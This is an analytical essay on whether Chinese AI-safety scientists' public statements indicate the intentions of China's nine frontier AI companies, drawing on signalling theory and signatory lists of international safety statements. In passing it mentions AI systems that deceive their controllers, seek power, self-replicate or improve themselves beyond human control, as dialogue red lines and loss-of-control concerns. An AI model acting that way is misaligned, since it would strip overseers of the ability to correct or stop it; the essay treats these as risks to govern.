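# Whether China's safety-concerned scientists speak for its frontier AI companies

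## The two groups, and what it means to speak for a company

A small group of Chinese academics and former officials has become the country's best-known voice abroad on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI). Its members sign international statements and meet foreign scientists in track-two dialogues, which are unofficial talks where nobody negotiates for a government. Other people build China's frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and nine companies lead that work.

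A foreign official who hears a Beijing professor warn about runaway AI may conclude that Chinese developers share the worry and will act on it. That conclusion is justified only if the professor and the developers are linked, and they could be linked in several quite different ways.

### The scientists and the companies

"Scientists" is a loose label for the group, since one of its most prominent members is a career diplomat. Four of the seven people who matter most here work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, leads Tsinghua's College of AI and helps convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western experts. Xue Lan, a policy scholar who advises China's cabinet, the State Council, heads the university's Institute for AI International Governance. The diplomat, Fu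 Ying, is a former vice minister of foreign affairs who runs Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. Zhang Ya-Qin, the founding dean of the university's Institute for AI Industry Research, was a senior adviser to the first International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment that the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led.

The other three work elsewhere. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and has briefed the UN Security Council on AI. Zhou Bowen directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory and, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* records, chairs a standards group that held its first meeting in March 2026. Huang Tiejun, a professor at Peking University, chairs the Beijing Academy of AI, a nonprofit laboratory that built one of China's earliest large language models. So the group includes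 people who run laboratories, but those laboratories are state-backed research institutes, and none of the nine companies answers to them.

Several of the seven came together in the China AI Safety and Development Association, which debuted at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) describe it in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* as a coalition of universities, state-backed research centres and bodies under the industry ministry. They found no sign that it had dedicated staff or a separate budget, and its English-language website had no apparent Chinese version. The association's main job was to represent China in conversations abroad.

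Four of the companies were large internet businesses long before they trained language models. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, makes the Qwen models. Baidu runs China's best-known search engine and makes Ernie. ByteDance, the developer of TikTok, makes the Doubao assistant. Tencent owns the messaging service WeChat and makes Hunyuan.

The other five are younger and exist mainly to build AI. DeepSeek shook financial markets in January 2025 with R1, a reasoning model whose parameters anyone could download. Moonshot makes the Kimi models, MiniMax makes models for text, speech and video, and StepFun, based in Shanghai, makes the Step series. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, makes the GLM models. MiniMax and Zhipu have published prospectuses for stock-market listings. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #25* describes these documents as a new way to see how such firms talk about safety.

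### Anquan and loss of control

When a Chinese scientist and a Chinese company both promise "AI safety", they may mean different things. The Chinese word, *anquan* (安全), covers both safety and security, including political security. A promise of AI *anquan* could mean that a model will not help anyone make a pathogen, that hackers will not get into the servers, or that a chatbot will not stray from the official line on Taiwan.

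To see what anquan means in practice, Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and official language, examined standards that China's internet regulator released in March 2025. The standards list 31 main risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values". Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. Ten of the 17 companies that had signed an industry pledge on AI anquan in December 2024 contributed to the standards, so Colville takes the standards as a fair guide to what the signatories meant by the word. He also asked models from DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba to recommend programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. DeepSeek's and Zhipu's models named none and praised the government's efforts instead, while Alibaba's offered some along with government-sponsored ones.

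Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, argues that official uses of anquan have begun to include the catastrophic risks that worry foreign researchers. His reading gained some support in September 2026, when Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, reported in its newsletter *AI Safety in China* that China's AI regulator had flagged both biological risks and loss of control. The two readings are compatible, because anquan seems to have gained a new meaning while keeping its older ones. A listener therefore has to ask each time which risk the speaker means.

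Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Yao and Xue, with others, co-wrote a 2024 article in the journal *Science* that warned of an "irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". Chinese experts also use the phrase more loosely. Zhang Bo, one of the founders of the field in China, told a 2022 conference that people had "already lost control" of machines whose intelligence was still rudimentary. The essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* explains that he was referring to how hard neural networks already are to control, not to machines that resist shutdown. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of human-level AI but gave it a medium-to-low priority because it thought the event unlikely in the near term.

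### Four senses of "speaking for"

Observers in both the United States and China tend to treat a country's companies, experts and government as one actor. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on Chinese military analysts who reacted to AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind, by treating the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. Foreigners make the same mistake about China when they take a Tsinghua professor's warning for DeepSeek's policy, unless something connects the two.

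An everyday example helps distinguish the possible connections. A landlord owns a block of flats with a bad roof, and the tenants want to know whether he will replace the roof before winter.

- **Mandate.** His letting agent has his written authority to make promises for him. If the agent promises a new roof, the tenants have someone to sue. The agent may privately think the roof is fine, may not know whether the landlord can pay, and has never changed his mind about anything.
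- **Shared views.** His sister agrees with him that bad roofs are dangerous. She cannot commit him to repairs, he does not take her advice, and he has let dangerous roofs leak before, so her opinion is a poor guide to what he will do.
- **Prediction.** A tenant of twenty years knows that he repairs things only after a ceiling comes down. She has no authority from him and no hold over him, and she thinks his attitude is disgraceful.
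- **Influence.** His bank manager can refuse to renew his mortgage unless he fixes the roof. The manager can promise the tenants nothing on his behalf, has no views about roofs, and cannot tell whether he will do the work or simply sell the building.

In the Chinese case, each link needs its own kind of evidence. Evidence of a mandate would be a company's authorisation, either its name beside the signature or a representative it had sent. A senior job title is not enough. The economist Joseph Farrell wrote about communication in 1996 while he was chief economist of the US Federal Communications Commission, and the first page carried a note that his views should not be taken as the Commission's. A professor who advises the State Council is in a similar position, and even a mandate from the state would not be a mandate from Alibaba. The China AI Safety and Development Association says it has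 government backing, which is therefore relevant to who may represent the country but does not settle who may make commitments for a developer.

To learn whether a company shares the scientists' views, one has to look at what its founders and engineers say when they speak for themselves. One also has to know what the scientists believe, which is hard to establish. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* allows that a prominent Chinese expert may be sincere, may be performing for an imagined group of farsighted technologists, or may be repeating a message on instruction. The essay leans towards sincerity for most of the remarks it collects, because the speakers made many of them in Chinese, to Chinese audiences, without any publicity in English. That is a good argument that the remarks were not meant to impress foreigners, but it only concerns what the scientists themselves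 believe, and they can be sincere and still be wrong about a company.

Checking whether the scientists' statements predict a company's conduct requires a record of what the company has done. The scientists have influence if a company changes its behaviour in a way it would not have without them, and this is the hardest of the four to establish from outside.

China's rules on AI companions show that a group's statements can predict what companies will do even if the group neither represents the companies nor shares their views. Regulators required companies to curb features that foster emotional dependence by July 15, 2026, and FDD's *China Is Treating AI Companions as a National Security Risk* (2026) reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent removed or restructured their companion features in response. The regulators had no mandate from those companies and no need to share their commercial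 outlook, but their announcement was an excellent guide to what the companies would do because the regulators could enforce it. The scientists have no such power of their own, but several of them have influence with people who do, and Singer and colleagues describe Chinese academics as a main channel through which policy ideas reach the leadership. The scientists' views could therefore come to predict what companies do by shaping regulation, even if no company agrees with them.

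### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists have studied a general form of this problem for half a century. One party knows something that another wants to know, but may have reasons to distort it.

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, set out the classic solution with an example about hiring. An employer faces two kinds of worker, one worth 1 to the firm and the other worth 2, and cannot tell them apart. The employer can see only how much education each worker has, *y*. Education costs the less productive workers *y* and the more productive ones *y*/2, perhaps because they find study easier. The employer decides to pay 2 to anyone whose education reaches some threshold *y\** and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker will not study if 1 > 2 − *y\**, that is, if the threshold is above 1. A more productive worker will study up to the threshold if 2 − *y\**/2 > 1, that is, if the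 threshold is below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the workers perfectly, even though education in this example does not make them better at the job.

Spence's argument depends on what he calls the critical assumption, that the signal costs less for those who have the quality than for those who lack it. If it costs everyone the same, everyone makes the same choice and the employer learns nothing. A company that spends a fortune on a safety conference therefore proves little if a competitor with no plans to test its models would have spent the same. Here, a costly signal means an act that a party without the stated intention would find too costly to imitate.

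Most communication, by contrast, is cheap talk, meaning that the speaker faces no penalty if the words prove false. Some of it can still be informative. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) illustrates this with a job applicant called Sally. In the first version, Sally would hate a job that did not suit her, so she has no reason to lie about her ability and the employer can believe her. In the second, one job pays better and Sally wants it whatever her ability, so the employer learns nothing from her claim to be able.

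Many real cases fall between those two. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender whose interests partly match the receiver's. In equilibrium, the sender reveals only which of several ranges the truth falls in, much as a job applicant might credibly claim to be "fairly experienced" when nobody would believe a precise figure. The receiver can learn more when the two parties' interests are closer.

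By that standard, the scientists' statements may be quite informative about the scientists themselves, because a Chinese and a British researcher who both fear a catastrophe have little reason to mislead each other about it. But the sender in these models knows the fact in question, as Sally knows her own ability. A professor at Tsinghua, however honest, does not know what tests Moonshot plans for its next model unless someone at Moonshot has said so. Reputation does not solve this problem either. Spence notes that people who appear in a market repeatedly can invest in a reputation for reliability, and Yao certainly has one to protect. It would suffer if he misreported his own beliefs, but it is much less clear that it would suffer if a company he does not run skipped its tests.

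Political scientists took up the same ideas to explain how governments convince one another that they mean what they say. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two methods. A leader can *tie hands*, for example by making a public promise that voters will punish the leader for breaking. Or a leader can *sink costs* by paying for something up front, such as mobilising troops. In Fearon's model, leaders do not bluff with either method, and on average they do better by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war.

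Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that Fearon's two methods differ both in when the sender pays the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the sender does later. Varying these separately gives four mechanisms. Quek adds *installment costs*, which the sender pays later whatever it does, and *reducible costs*, which the sender pays now and can recover by keeping the promise. In Quek's experiments, all four mechanisms made a sender more credible when the costs were high, but only reducible costs did so when the costs were low.

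In 2023 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, applied this scheme to AI. CSET's *Decoding Intentions* treats companies as well as governments as senders, and one of its three case studies is about the release of large language models.

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | What keeping the promise does to the cost | CSET's examples for AI |
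|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Avoids it | Public commitments to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Nothing | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later | Nothing | Sustained verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | At the start | Offsets it over time | Investments in more interpretable models |

CSET also cautions that companies may judge costs differently from governments, so a gesture that looks costly to a diplomat may look trivial to a chief executive, or the reverse. It adds that messages from the public and private sectors can strengthen each other when they agree. The scientists' statements could therefore add weight to a company's own promise, even if they prove little alone.

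All four mechanisms, though, require the party that makes the promise to be the one that bears the burden of it. If Xue Lan signs a statement in favour of rigorous testing and Tencent then does none, Xue may be embarrassed, but Tencent has broken no promise, because the statement never bound it.

Even when a company itself bears the burden of sending a signal, the signal can become outdated. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. In the standard models, a sender's intentions stay fixed, but real intentions change as people leave or the potential reward grows. They have the United States government in mind, but the point applies just as easily to a start-up that goes public or suddenly falls a month behind a rival. A founder could make a sincere promise in 2024 and have different priorities two years later.

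### A worked example with invented numbers

Spence describes an employer who starts with a prior belief and uses signals to reach a posterior one. This update follows Bayes' rule, which shows how much a given piece of evidence should change an observer's belief. The figures that follow are invented for illustration.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that a company intends serious testing for catastrophic risks. Then a group of scientists signs a statement calling for such testing. If the scientists were 90% likely to sign whatever the company intended, the observer has learned nothing about the company and the estimate stays at 30%, however eminent the scientists are and however strong the wording is.

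Now suppose the scientists are weakly linked to the company, perhaps because one of them advises it and would hesitate to sign if its managers were hostile to testing. The chance of a signature is then 90% if the company intends to test and 80% if it does not. Since 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27 and 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56, the observer's belief that the company intends to test rises from 30% to 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.56), or about 33%.

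Suppose instead that the company lets an outside body test its model and publish the results. If a company with serious intentions would do this 60% of the time, and a company without them would do it 15% of the time because the results might embarrass it, the same calculation gives 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.105), or about 63%. If the company could have arranged a test and did not, the belief that its intentions are serious falls from 30% to about 17%.

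The outside test changes an observer's belief much more because a company with serious intentions is four times as likely to produce it as one without them. For the signature with the weak link, the ratio is only 1.125. An observer would need about twelve independent statements of that kind to match one test, so twelve from the same seven people would fall far short.

The signature would be stronger evidence if a company with no plans to test were less likely to produce it. If the company had to authorise the signature, one with no such plans would have a reason to refuse, and the chance of seeing a signature from it might drop from 80% to 40%. A single statement would then raise the belief that the company plans to test from 30% to about 49%.

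## What the scientists have signed, and in whose name

If a company had authorised any of the scientists' statements, evidence of this would most likely appear in the list of signatories. Most of these lists give each signatory's post. The counts below rely on those posts and include only people who worked for one of the nine companies when they signed.

Few people from China's frontier AI companies signed statements from the first four International Dialogues on AI Safety. Between October 2023 and July 2025, 25 people based in China signed at least one. Two of them worked for Zhipu, one for ByteDance and one for StepFun. Nobody from Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot or Tencent signed any.

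### The 2023 statement on extinction risk

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and invited experts to sign it. The statement contained no demands on developers, not even a request that they test their models, so a company head could sign it without having to change anything.

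Leaders of several Western companies signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and the chief technology officers of OpenAI and Microsoft. TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) identified three signatories from China among the more than 370 at the launch, all academics: Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhan Xianyuan of Tsinghua and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Singer and colleagues write that Chinese industry leaders signed too. They may mean Alvin Wang Graylin, who signed as China president of HTC, a Taiwanese electronics company that is not one of the nine.

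The list shows that no Chinese counterpart of Altman endorsed the sentence at its launch, but it is much weaker evidence that any of them refused. The organisers confirmed each name by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, and an American nonprofit probably had better contacts at OpenAI than at Tencent. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were large and well known, but their executives may never have received an invitation. Some of the nine were also very new, and DeepSeek did not yet exist.

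### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The dialogues began in October 2023, when Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin convened the first meeting with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. The Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit that takes no money from corporate AI labs, runs the dialogues. At each meeting the participants draft and sign a statement. Five meetings have taken place, and the statements' demands on developers have become more specific.

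The first group met in October 2023 at Ditchley, a country house near Oxford, just before the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park. Its members wanted developers to register and audit their advanced systems, to have procedures for shutting them down instantly, and to spend about 30% of their research budgets on safety. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* includes the group's text, which also calls on governments to "rein in reckless competition". The four signatories from China were Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi and Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, and none of them worked for any of China's frontier AI companies.

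**Beijing, March 2024.** The second statement has the strongest company presence. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists 24 signatories, 13 of them from China. They include Zhang Peng, listed as founder and chief executive of Zhipu, and Li Hang, ByteDance's head of research. Tian Tian, who runs the AI security firm RealAI, and the investor Edward Tian also signed, but neither came from one of the nine companies.

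They signed a set of red lines under which nobody should develop an AI system that can copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, deceive its creators, help build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. That is a serious thing for the head of a model developer to endorse. No employee of a leading Western laboratory signed them, so the Chinese companies were better represented than their American rivals. But on the second day the scientists took the red lines to a meeting with senior Chinese officials and chief executives, so apart from Zhang Peng and Li Hang, the companies seem to have been part of the audience.

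In Venice in September 2024, the signatories put the burden of proof on developers, who "must demonstrate to domestic authorities" that their systems will not cross the red lines, according to the text in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. Under the statement, countries could make access to their markets depend on compliance. The only company signatory from China was Tang Jie, listed as both Zhipu's chief scientist and a professor at Tsinghua. On the American side, Sam Bowman was likewise both a researcher at Anthropic and a professor at New York University. The organisers' list omits Zhang Ya-Qin, but a separate directory of participants, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, marks him as a signatory. Including him, 12 signatories were from China.

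The fourth meeting, held in Shanghai in July 2025, dealt with AI systems that deceive the people meant to control them. Its participants wanted governments to require safety evaluations, attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour before release, and monitoring afterwards. They also called for red lines that outsiders could verify. Of the 32 signatories, 15 were from China. The only one of them who worked for one of the nine companies was Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of StepFun. Bowman signed again, as did Dan Hendrycks, the head of the Center for AI Safety and an adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI.

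Zhou Bowen attended the Shanghai meeting, which his laboratory helped to host. Two of the laboratory's researchers signed, but his name is not on the list. There could be many reasons for that, including an oversight, but hosting or attending a dialogue does not amount to endorsing its conclusions.

Two other signatories, Wei Kai and Hu Naying, work for the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state think tank, and chair groups within the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. The alliance organised the industry pledge of December 2024, so these two are the closest on the list to representatives of the industry as a whole. But the industry ministry guides the alliance, and the companies signed its pledge in their own names, which they would hardly have needed to do if Wei's signature could commit them.

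The fifth statement, from London in April 2026, concerns attacks by criminals, terrorists and other private actors who use AI. It contains the most detailed requests to developers so far. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the full text. Under its proposals, governments and developers would agree on thresholds of hacking ability that trigger testing before release and, if necessary, a delay. A "legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone" would set these thresholds. For the models most capable of cyberattacks, developers would check users' identities and give trusted defenders early access so that they could repair weaknesses first.

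The London group singled out open-weight models because developers cannot recall them after release. It wanted developers to look for ways to remove the most dangerous biological knowledge from the data before training these models. That would mean extra work for DeepSeek and every other company that releases open-weight models. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin as signatories and mentions nobody from a company.

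| Statement | Signatories from China | Employees of the nine companies | Employees of leading Western labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk, May 2023 | 3 at launch | None | Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, among others |
| Ditchley, October 2023 | 4 | None | None |
| Beijing, March 2024 | 13 | Zhang Peng (Zhipu), Li Hang (ByteDance) | None |
| Venice, September 2024 | 12 | Tang Jie (Zhipu) | Sam Bowman (Anthropic) |
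| Shanghai, July 2025 | 15 | Zhu Yibo (StepFun) | Sam Bowman (Anthropic) |

The four company signatories are senior, and on the dialogue statements they outrank the one Anthropic researcher. But each signed only once, whereas Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed all four dialogue statements in the table. One person from Zhipu signed in Beijing and another in Venice, but nobody from the company signed in Shanghai. If Zhipu had adopted the dialogues as company policy, one might expect someone from the company to have signed there too, although invitations or scheduling could also explain the gap.

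### The superintelligence statement

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that development could be safe and controllable, and until the public strongly supported it. Of the statements discussed here, this one has the shortest list of demands and the most signatures, more than 71,000.

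This text is the most demanding for a company trying to build such a system, because the company would have to stop. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes Russell, who signed it, as saying that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Even on Russell's softer reading, a developer would have to satisfy other people before it could continue.

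Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin both signed the letter, according to Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures*. The letter was also discussed inside China, where China Daily's *Superintelligence development* carried a February 2026 interview between Zeng Yi and a commentator from the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper.

It is less clear whether a Chinese company head signed. The Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* mentions a "Peng Zhang" among the AI company executives who signed, but does not name his employer. This could be Zhipu's Zhang Peng, who had already signed the Beijing red lines, or somebody else, as both names are common. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* found that no leader of an AI company had signed this one by October 2025, but this may refer only to the largest Western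 firms.

Zhang Peng's own remarks also do little to settle whether the signature is his. The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI says full artificial superintelligence unlikely by 2030* reports that, three weeks before the statement came out, he told reporters superintelligence was too vague a concept to attach to a date. Someone with that view might sign a call to prohibit superintelligence, or might consider one premature. The count here excludes the signature. If it is his, the head of a leading Chinese developer has gone further than Altman, Hassabis or Amodei, who did not sign, although researchers from their companies did.

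### Personal signatures

Everyone on these lists signed as an individual. The posts beside their names identify them, and nothing in the lists suggests that their signatures also commit their employers. Kwok-Yan Lam, a Singaporean professor, signed in Beijing and Venice with Singapore's AI Safety Institute among his affiliations. It is hard to believe that anyone intended his signature to commit that institute, or Tang Jie's to commit both Zhipu and Tsinghua.

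The organisers' checks were also about individuals. When the Center for AI Safety confirmed a name by email, it established that the person had signed, and it did not need to find out whether their employer approved. Li Hang may well have asked somebody at ByteDance before he signed in Beijing, because large companies tend to be wary of public statements by senior staff. But even if ByteDance allowed him to express an opinion, that would not mean it had instructed him to make a promise on its behalf.

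Zhang Peng is the hardest case because, as a chief executive, he has less need of anyone's permission. He could have committed Zhipu to the red lines, but he signed a recommendation about what the world should prohibit. His signature is evidence of his opinions, and he may be entirely sincere, but it does not bind his company. He may even want the rules precisely because he does not want Zhipu to pay for safety measures while its competitors save the money.

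Altman, Hassabis and Amodei likewise signed the extinction statement without giving the Center for AI Safety authority to speak for their companies, and its one sentence committed them to nothing. The difference between the two countries in 2023 was that the heads of three leading Western laboratories had signed and no head of a Chinese laboratory had. That is important evidence about whether the companies share the scientists' worries, but it does little to show that anyone in either group had a mandate to speak for the companies.

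The wording of the dialogue statements also supports this. Most of the demands are for governments to require tests from developers, receive the evidence and enforce the thresholds. A company that had already decided to run those tests could have said so. A few companies have made promises in their own names elsewhere, and those documents are much better evidence of a company's commitments than anything the scientists have signed.

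### The China AI Safety and Development Association

An organisation can hold a mandate even if its members sign as private individuals. The obvious candidate is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), the coalition that represents the country in talks with foreign safety institutes. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* lists its leaders as Yao, Xue Lan, Zeng Yi, Zhou Bowen, Wei Kai and Xu Wei, a computer scientist at Tsinghua. None of them comes from the nine companies. CnAISDA's address and telephone number belong to Tsinghua. Fu Ying is its main public voice, although Singer and colleagues noticed that its website did not mention her.

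Fu wrote that the association was "established with government support". In a Carnegie Endowment study, Singer and colleagues judged its leaders' claim of support credible, but could not determine what the support was or which part of the government had given it. Their best guess was the National Development and Reform Commission, the powerful economic planning agency. AI Frontiers reports that an official from that agency later publicly confirmed the government's backing. The association therefore appears to have some loosely defined authority to represent China, but not to make promises for developers.

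The association does not test developers' models either, and Singer and colleagues found few signs that it would start. They suspect that China's leaders backed it mainly to get the country a seat at international meetings. In the association's name, safety comes before development in English but after it in Chinese. At Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2025, companies renewed their safety pledge under its auspices, but again they made the pledge themselves.

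Foreign readers can easily miss this distinction. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of quotations compiled by the American AI safety nonprofit MIRI, presents remarks by the association's leaders together with speeches by Xi Jinping and other officials. It is a useful guide to what Chinese officials and academics have said about catastrophic risk, but none of the people it quotes works for a company that builds frontier models.

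### Where the scientists disagree

Unlike most authorised spokesmen, the scientists have no agreed position to work from, and they contradict one another on several points that would matter to a developer.

Yao and Zeng Yi are the most alarmed. At a 2024 conference in Shanghai, Yao compared advanced AI to a new species far more powerful than humans and said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". In April 2026, on a panel with the US senator Bernie Sanders, Zeng said that nobody had a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to rule out a catastrophe. On the same panel, Xue Lan talked mostly about institutions and complained that existing agreements on AI were fragmented and less effective than they should be.

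Huang Tiejun's position is harder to determine. In 2015 he wrote hopefully about a "superbrain" that might be less narrow-minded than people and might absorb humanity into a grander stage of evolution. Like Zeng, he signed a 2023 open letter asking laboratories to stop training the largest models for six months. He later argued that if a spear is too sharp, one should build a stronger shield rather than blunt the spear. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* found no sign that he had changed his mind about the pause, so it is unclear whether he would advise a company to slow down. The essay also says that the academy he chairs has not produced much safety research.

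Zhou Bowen's "AI-45° Law" does not call for a pause but holds that safety and capability should advance at the same rate, which would appear on a graph as a 45-degree line. He has put resources behind it, and his laboratory does some of China's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities. He also wants developers to build safety in from the start. But the essay's author looked at SafeWork-R1, the model meant to demonstrate this approach, and saw no fundamental difference between its training and that of other companies' models.

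Zhang Bo thinks the present generation of AI is unreliable and hard to explain, and that researchers need a new kind that combines learning from data with explicit knowledge. He also doubts that complete control is possible because, in his view, an intelligent machine needs some freedom and initiative. In 2022 he dismissed the danger that people would use AI to create weapons, though he may have changed his mind since. In 2024 the Beijing signatories made that use of AI one of their red lines. Zhang is not on any of the first four dialogue lists, but he is chief scientist of RealAI, the security firm whose chief executive signed in Beijing and Shanghai. RealAI sells safeguards, so it gains when people worry about safety.

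The disagreement with the most direct commercial consequences is about open weights. When Fu Ying introduced CnAISDA in February 2025, she disagreed with Bengio, who fears that open release of powerful models could lead to catastrophe. She conceded that such models may be easier to misuse, but argued that their openness helps people find problems. Fourteen months later, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin joined Bengio in signing the London statement, which makes a case for delaying the release of the most dangerous open-weight models. Fu's position would suit a company such as DeepSeek, whose next release the London proposals could delay.

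## What company founders and engineers say about the risks

The scientists have no authority to speak for the companies, but their views could still be a fair guide to the companies' thinking if the people who run the laboratories share them. Those people talk a great deal about how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people do, but much less about its dangers.

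They also give fewer interviews than their American counterparts. OODA Loop's *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng Breaks His Silence* notes that Chinese founders tend to avoid the media. Much of the evidence therefore comes from a few speeches, one unconfirmed transcript and some conversations with visitors. Most of it reaches foreign readers in abridged translation.

When founders and engineers do mention risk, they may mean a catastrophe such as losing control of an AI system, a harm to society such as mass unemployment, or trouble with the regulator over a chatbot's output. The scientists' statements are about catastrophe. Tang Jie of Zhipu has also talked about catastrophe, but most of the other leaders quoted below have not.

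### Self-improvement and loss of control

On January 10, 2026, Tsinghua University and Zhipu held the AGI-Next conference in Beijing. Leading figures from four companies spoke there about where they thought AI was heading. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* gives an abridged translation.

Tang, a Tsinghua professor and Zhipu's founder, told the audience that computers can store more than people, write more complex programs and search faster. He said these abilities together might produce what people call superintelligence. He also thought AI might one day be conscious, and called self-awareness in models "worth exploring". The translated talk contains no warning about either prospect.

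Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's chief executive, spoke mostly about training methods, but he also quoted a conversation with Kimi, his company's model, about why people should keep developing AGI. The reasons given were that abandoning AGI would mean giving up the upper limit of human civilisation, and that fear must not halt progress. Yang evidently knows there is an argument for stopping and rejects it. ChinaTalk's summary does not record which fears he had in mind or what Moonshot does about them.

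The speakers from Tencent and Alibaba discussed the subject in engineering terms. Yao Shunyu, who had left OpenAI to become Tencent's principal AI researcher, argued that AI was already improving itself, since Anthropic's Claude had written 95% of the code for its own project. He expected gradual change rather than a sudden leap. Lin Junyang, then the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, said progress was linear and only felt exponential to the people watching it. He estimated that the United States had ten to a hundred times as much computing power as China, and said serving customers used up most of what his side had.

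Someone who expects steady progress, with time to correct mistakes, has less reason to fear losing control of AI than someone who expects a sudden jump. According to ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, more and more Chinese AI scientists see self-improvement as a promising route to AGI, but their picture of it differs from the rapid, software-driven explosion that people in Silicon Valley discuss.

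The views of Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, are harder to judge because he rarely speaks publicly. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* translates an interview from July 2024 and calls it rare. In May 2026 he talked to investors for four hours, and The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* gives selected answers from an unofficial record that he has not confirmed. According to that record, he said that the arrival of AGI will have "no critical point" but will be "non-linear", because AI can speed up the research that produces it. He saw no limit to the growth of language models. He also said that the first purpose of DeepSeek's next model was to help the company build the one after it.

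One investor asked Liang about models that train themselves, and another asked whether human taste would still matter once AI could evolve on its own. Both questions gave him a chance to mention control, but he did not do so in the published answers. This is only weak evidence about his views, because The Low Down withheld parts of the transcript and described some of it as sensitive. He may also have seen no reason to discuss danger with people who had come to hear about returns.

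Tang became more specific as 2026 went on. Popa's *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* (2026) reports that he told staff in a July memo that real safety comes from broad participation, sharing and oversight rather than from technological barriers. On open weights, that puts him closer to Fu Ying than to the scientists who signed the London statement. The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with Touch High Plan* describes his programme for the company, which included "fully self training" and security constraints that would grow with the model's abilities. The Chinese technology press seems to have been less interested in the safety part. 36氪's *智谱创始人唐杰发内部信* (2026) introduces his July letter to staff by listing Zhipu's new bets on long tasks, autonomous agents and self-evolution.

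凤凰网's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026) reports that by September one of Zhipu's models, GLM-5.3-Flash, had spent two weeks improving the software that runs it and had tripled its throughput. Tang wrote that Zhipu was still far from recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds better AI, but that the smallest version of the loop already existed. People still set the goals and reviewed every high-risk change. The week before, Zhipu had raised 33.5 billion yuan and earmarked 60% of it for self-improvement.

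Then, in November, Tang addressed the danger directly, arguing that systems able to improve their own development could transform research but also create new risks for human oversight (Li, *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*, 2026). He has also said that recursive self-improvement will need international cooperation to "guarantee the safety for not just one country, but for all the world" (quoted in Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 1, 2026).

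Tang names the same danger that the scientists do, and he is talking about technology his own company is building. His rule that people review every high-risk change is consistent with the red lines that Zhipu's chief executive signed in Beijing in 2024, which would forbid AI to improve itself without human approval.

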